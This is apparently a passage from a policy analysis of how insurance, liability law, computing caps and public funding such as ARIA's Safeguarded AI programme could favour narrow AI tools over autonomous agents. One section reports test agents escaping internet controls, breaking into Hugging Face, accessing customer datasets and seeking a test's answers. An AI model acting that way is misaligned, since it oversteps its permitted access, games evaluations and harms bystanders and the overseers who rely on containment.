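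Insurers could charge more to cover autonomous systems, but some new policy wording depends on what a system generates rather than whether it acts alone. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes optional exclusions that Verisk, which writes standard policy terms, introduced in January 2026. They define generative AI as a trained model that can create "content or responses". A chatbot that only gives advice clearly fits this definition, while a fraud filter that blocks payments by itself may not, though "responses" could be read broadly enough to include it. The wording could therefore make some tools harder to insure than some narrow autonomous systems.

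Insurers seem keen to use the exclusions. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes says more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use them (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). S&P Global reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked to limit their liability for AI claims, while the start-up Testudo wants to sell the missing cover. The head of the insurance broker Marsh has called for more careful wording, because broad exclusions could leave customers unsure what their policies cover (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). If insurers learn to price agents separately, a company could compare the extra premium with the cost of a reviewer.

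### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models' hacking skills when its agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a lawsuit California filed in November (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and appeared to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

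California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state also says OpenAI obstructed its investigation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The court has not yet ruled on any of these claims.

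The direct penalties could be small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently. California also wants it to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged conduct and change its practices, which could cost far more than the penalties.

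The break-in harmed a bystander. OpenAI said it didn't affect customers' data or the products they use, so companies that bought OpenAI's agents lost nothing directly. They might still become more cautious, either because their own agents could do something similar or because they expect courts to become stricter.

### Whether buyers limited autonomy

Some buyers said they were becoming more cautious that summer. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) compares two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they let automated tests alone approve some changes to live software, or planned to within a year. In August, 56% said so. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

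These were small, separate groups of volunteers, with 140 respondents in August, so some of the change may come from who answered. But the first figure also fell among people with the final say on AI purchases, from 88% to 61%. Plumb says the surveys don't establish the cause. The Hugging Face break-in may have contributed, but respondents also had more ordinary reasons for caution. Among organisations that tested AI products before release, 61% had seen at least one pass and then fail in front of customers in the previous year.

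In a larger survey, by contrast, 70% of 1,100 technology and security managers said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). Only 49% said they could see and audit everything an agent did. More than half of the 3,600 decision-makers in another survey said their AI could act on its own, and 87% saw a gap in approval and control (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

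The surveys can all be right, because a company might let an agent reset passwords this year and still require approval before it changes the payment system. In the August survey, 32% of organisations with agents allowed unreviewed changes for particular low-risk agents or tasks. Buyers seem to be removing approval requirements one kind of task at a time, and sometimes restoring them after a failure. An Indian newspaper reported that fear of rogue agents was leading firms to limit autonomy, which fits this pattern (Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*, 2026).

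None of these findings is evidence that buyers are turning to narrow products. Companies can respond to a bad experience by restricting what a general agent may do, which is usually quicker than replacing it. But security managers often put off adding restrictions. In Zorz's survey, only a quarter named an explicit list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls. An executive at the security company Illumio explained that customers don't want to disrupt the work that made an agent useful. Illumio has an interest in stricter controls, but the explanation is plausible because a manager who has just automated a job has an obvious reason to delay them.

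### Product approval and public purchasing

Governments could support tools by requiring approval before sale, as regulators do for medical devices. This favours products with one stated purpose, since the maker of a general model might need separate approval for each use. It also favours standard products over custom ones, because a standard product's supplier can spread the cost of approval over many customers.

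Product rules can also support narrow systems that act on their own, as Europe's automatic braking requirement did for Mobileye. A law meant to keep decisions with people would have to require human approval of each important action as well as approval of the product.

A hospital could evade such a law, and save the licence fee and installation cost, by using a general chatbot for work that legally requires an approved product. Regulators could easily notice a company advertising an unapproved medical product, but not a doctor asking a chatbot about a patient on a personal phone. Enforcement is harder still against foreign suppliers, which can sell over the internet without an office in the country. Officials have much more control over physical goods such as cars, which they can inspect before registration.

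Public purchasing avoids part of the problem because an agency can require narrow, advisory systems in its contracts. Relins and Birks recommend that police forces do this where they can. A large health service or tax office could guarantee enough sales to pay for a product's development, even if private customers wanted agents. But its contract requirements wouldn't stop private customers from buying agents.

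A supplier could win such a contract by putting a general model inside a product with a narrow label. In the earlier letter-sorting example, this would save the $300,000 cost of building a specialised model. If the software ran on the supplier's own computers, the agency might never notice. The agency could require the supplier to name the underlying model and allow inspections, but it would first have to decide whether a general model restricted to one job counts as narrow. Individual officials could also use a chatbot privately to save an hour on a report. And a foreign government could secretly buy agents for its army to gain a military advantage that civilian contracts can't offset.

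### Liability that rises with autonomy

Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and lighter treatment for safer ones. Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. A simpler version would multiply damages when nobody had reviewed the decision that caused the harm.

Let D be the ordinary damages for an error, e the software's error rate, c the cost of a review and d the share of errors a reviewer catches. A firm that pays damages m times as large for unreviewed errors will keep its reviewer if:

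m > c/(e × D) + (1 − d)

In the earlier case, an error costs $2,000, a review costs $5 and catches 90% of errors, and the software is wrong in 0.1% of cases, so the multiplier has to exceed 2.6. Triple damages would work, because acting alone would cost $6 a case and review would cost $5.20. If the error rate fell to 0.01%, the multiplier would have to exceed 25. Better software thus requires either much heavier penalties or much cheaper review. Legislators might also reasonably question spending so much to prevent so few errors, unless some of the remaining ones could be catastrophic.

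A firm could claim to review every case and secretly stop. If no court ever found out, its cost would fall from $5.20 to $2 a case, saving $3.2 million a year on a million cases. Let q be the chance that a court discovers the missing review after an error. Letting the tool act alone then costs 2 + 4q dollars a case on average, so triple damages deter the firm only if q is above 80%. Courts are unlikely to discover missing reviews that often when about half of the organisations in Zorz's survey couldn't audit every action. A law could help by requiring courts to presume that nobody reviewed a decision unless the firm has records to prove it. The firm could still pay someone to approve each case in two seconds, but the records would show how short the reviews were.

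Courts can have trouble reaching a foreign company, but they can often reach somebody who imports or uses its product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and allows claims against importers when the manufacturer is outside the EU. It doesn't impose extra liability for autonomy, but a future law that did could also allow claims against importers.

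Liability works less well for the disasters that most worry advocates of tool AI. A company with $50 million can't pay more than that, whether it causes $100 million of damage or $100 billion. Compulsory insurance would make more money available for damages and give an insurer a reason to check the system. But it would depend on insurers being willing to offer this coverage, and several are trying to limit it.

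### Limits on computing power

Aguirre would also cap the computing power used to train and run AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that smaller models would still need huge amounts of specialised hardware, so chip makers would keep a large market. The cap would protect tools from competition with the most capable general agents, but not with agents below the limit, because a developer can make a permitted model autonomous with ordinary software.

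An AI company that broke the cap could sell a better model than its rivals. A government might hope for a military advantage or for faster growth, which the RAND model puts at an average of 3.8 percentage points a year for a world with agents. Either would struggle to hide a very large project. Assuming each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 chips use 150 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. Inspectors could look for chip orders, power connections and buildings of that size, even in another country.

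Smaller violations would be nearly impossible to detect. Harvey adapted a general model with about 150 processors, which would use 225 kilowatts at the same assumed 1.5 kilowatts each. A developer could also divide a large job among many data centres in different countries. Aguirre wants governments to pay for security features built into the chips, which might reveal or prevent this. Countries that make or buy the chips would have to agree to use those features.

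A fixed cap also gets weaker as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years a developer can match, within the cap, what once took eight times as much computing. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, against growing opposition from companies that had built businesses around it. Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments shows how much money one company already has at stake in access to more computing.

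### Safeguarded AI changes course

Governments can also pay for checkable systems that companies neglect. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that aimed to build AI systems with mathematical limits on their chance of doing harm. The programme's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), addressed the commercial objection that guaranteed safe AI would add no economic value beyond ordinary AI.

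The plan applied the guaranteed safe AI framework through a "gatekeeper" that checks another AI's proposals. For example, an electricity company might use a general model to suggest how much power each station should produce, and the gatekeeper would allow only plans proven to keep the chance of overloading a line below a set limit. ARIA also considered uses in transport, telecommunications, supply chains and clinical trials.

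ARIA planned to spend £5.4 million on about ten teams that would study what customers needed, then give two to four of them larger sums. It looked for industries where deployment could be worth billions of pounds and where an existing method offered a fair comparison. It hoped that at least one operator would be using a system in practice by 2028. This was a sensible test of the economic case for checkable AI, because a grid operator, for example, would have to prefer the new system to its existing one.

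ARIA changed the plan before running that test. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) explains why the programme's director, David Dalrymple, stopped an £18 million competition to develop specialised machine learning. Leading general models were improving so fast that he expected them to supply many of the necessary abilities, and he thought the competition would probably have ended with no winner. Harvey and OpenAI had also seen general models overtake their specialised work, but ARIA stopped before spending most of the money.

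By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, and a new thesis. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* says that ARIA moved the £18 million to software for writing and checking mathematical models and proofs. She also judged that timely international agreement to require gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now starts with cybersecurity, which the 2024 call had left out because people already accepted that verified software was possible and valuable. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build security software with computer-checked proofs, and a separate team will then try to break the software.

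ARIA still hopes to reach energy, supply chains and clinical trials, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. For now, it has dropped the specialised AI but kept the narrow software for checking AI. In its new thesis, ARIA also looks forward to AI working in fields that currently need a person at every step. If the programme succeeds, customers may have less reason to pay for human approval. That would support Aguirre's case for guaranteed limits on autonomous systems, but not Karnofsky's case for tools.

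Agent companies can use the publicly funded work without breaking any rule. ARIA releases its core software openly, so a company in any country can use it to make agents more reliable and keep the extra profit. Foreign governments can also subsidise agents instead of tools, openly in a civilian research budget or secretly in a military one. Public funds are small beside private spending, even with the C$300 million that Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. At $1.30 to the pound, Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter equalled the whole Safeguarded AI budget about every ten hours.
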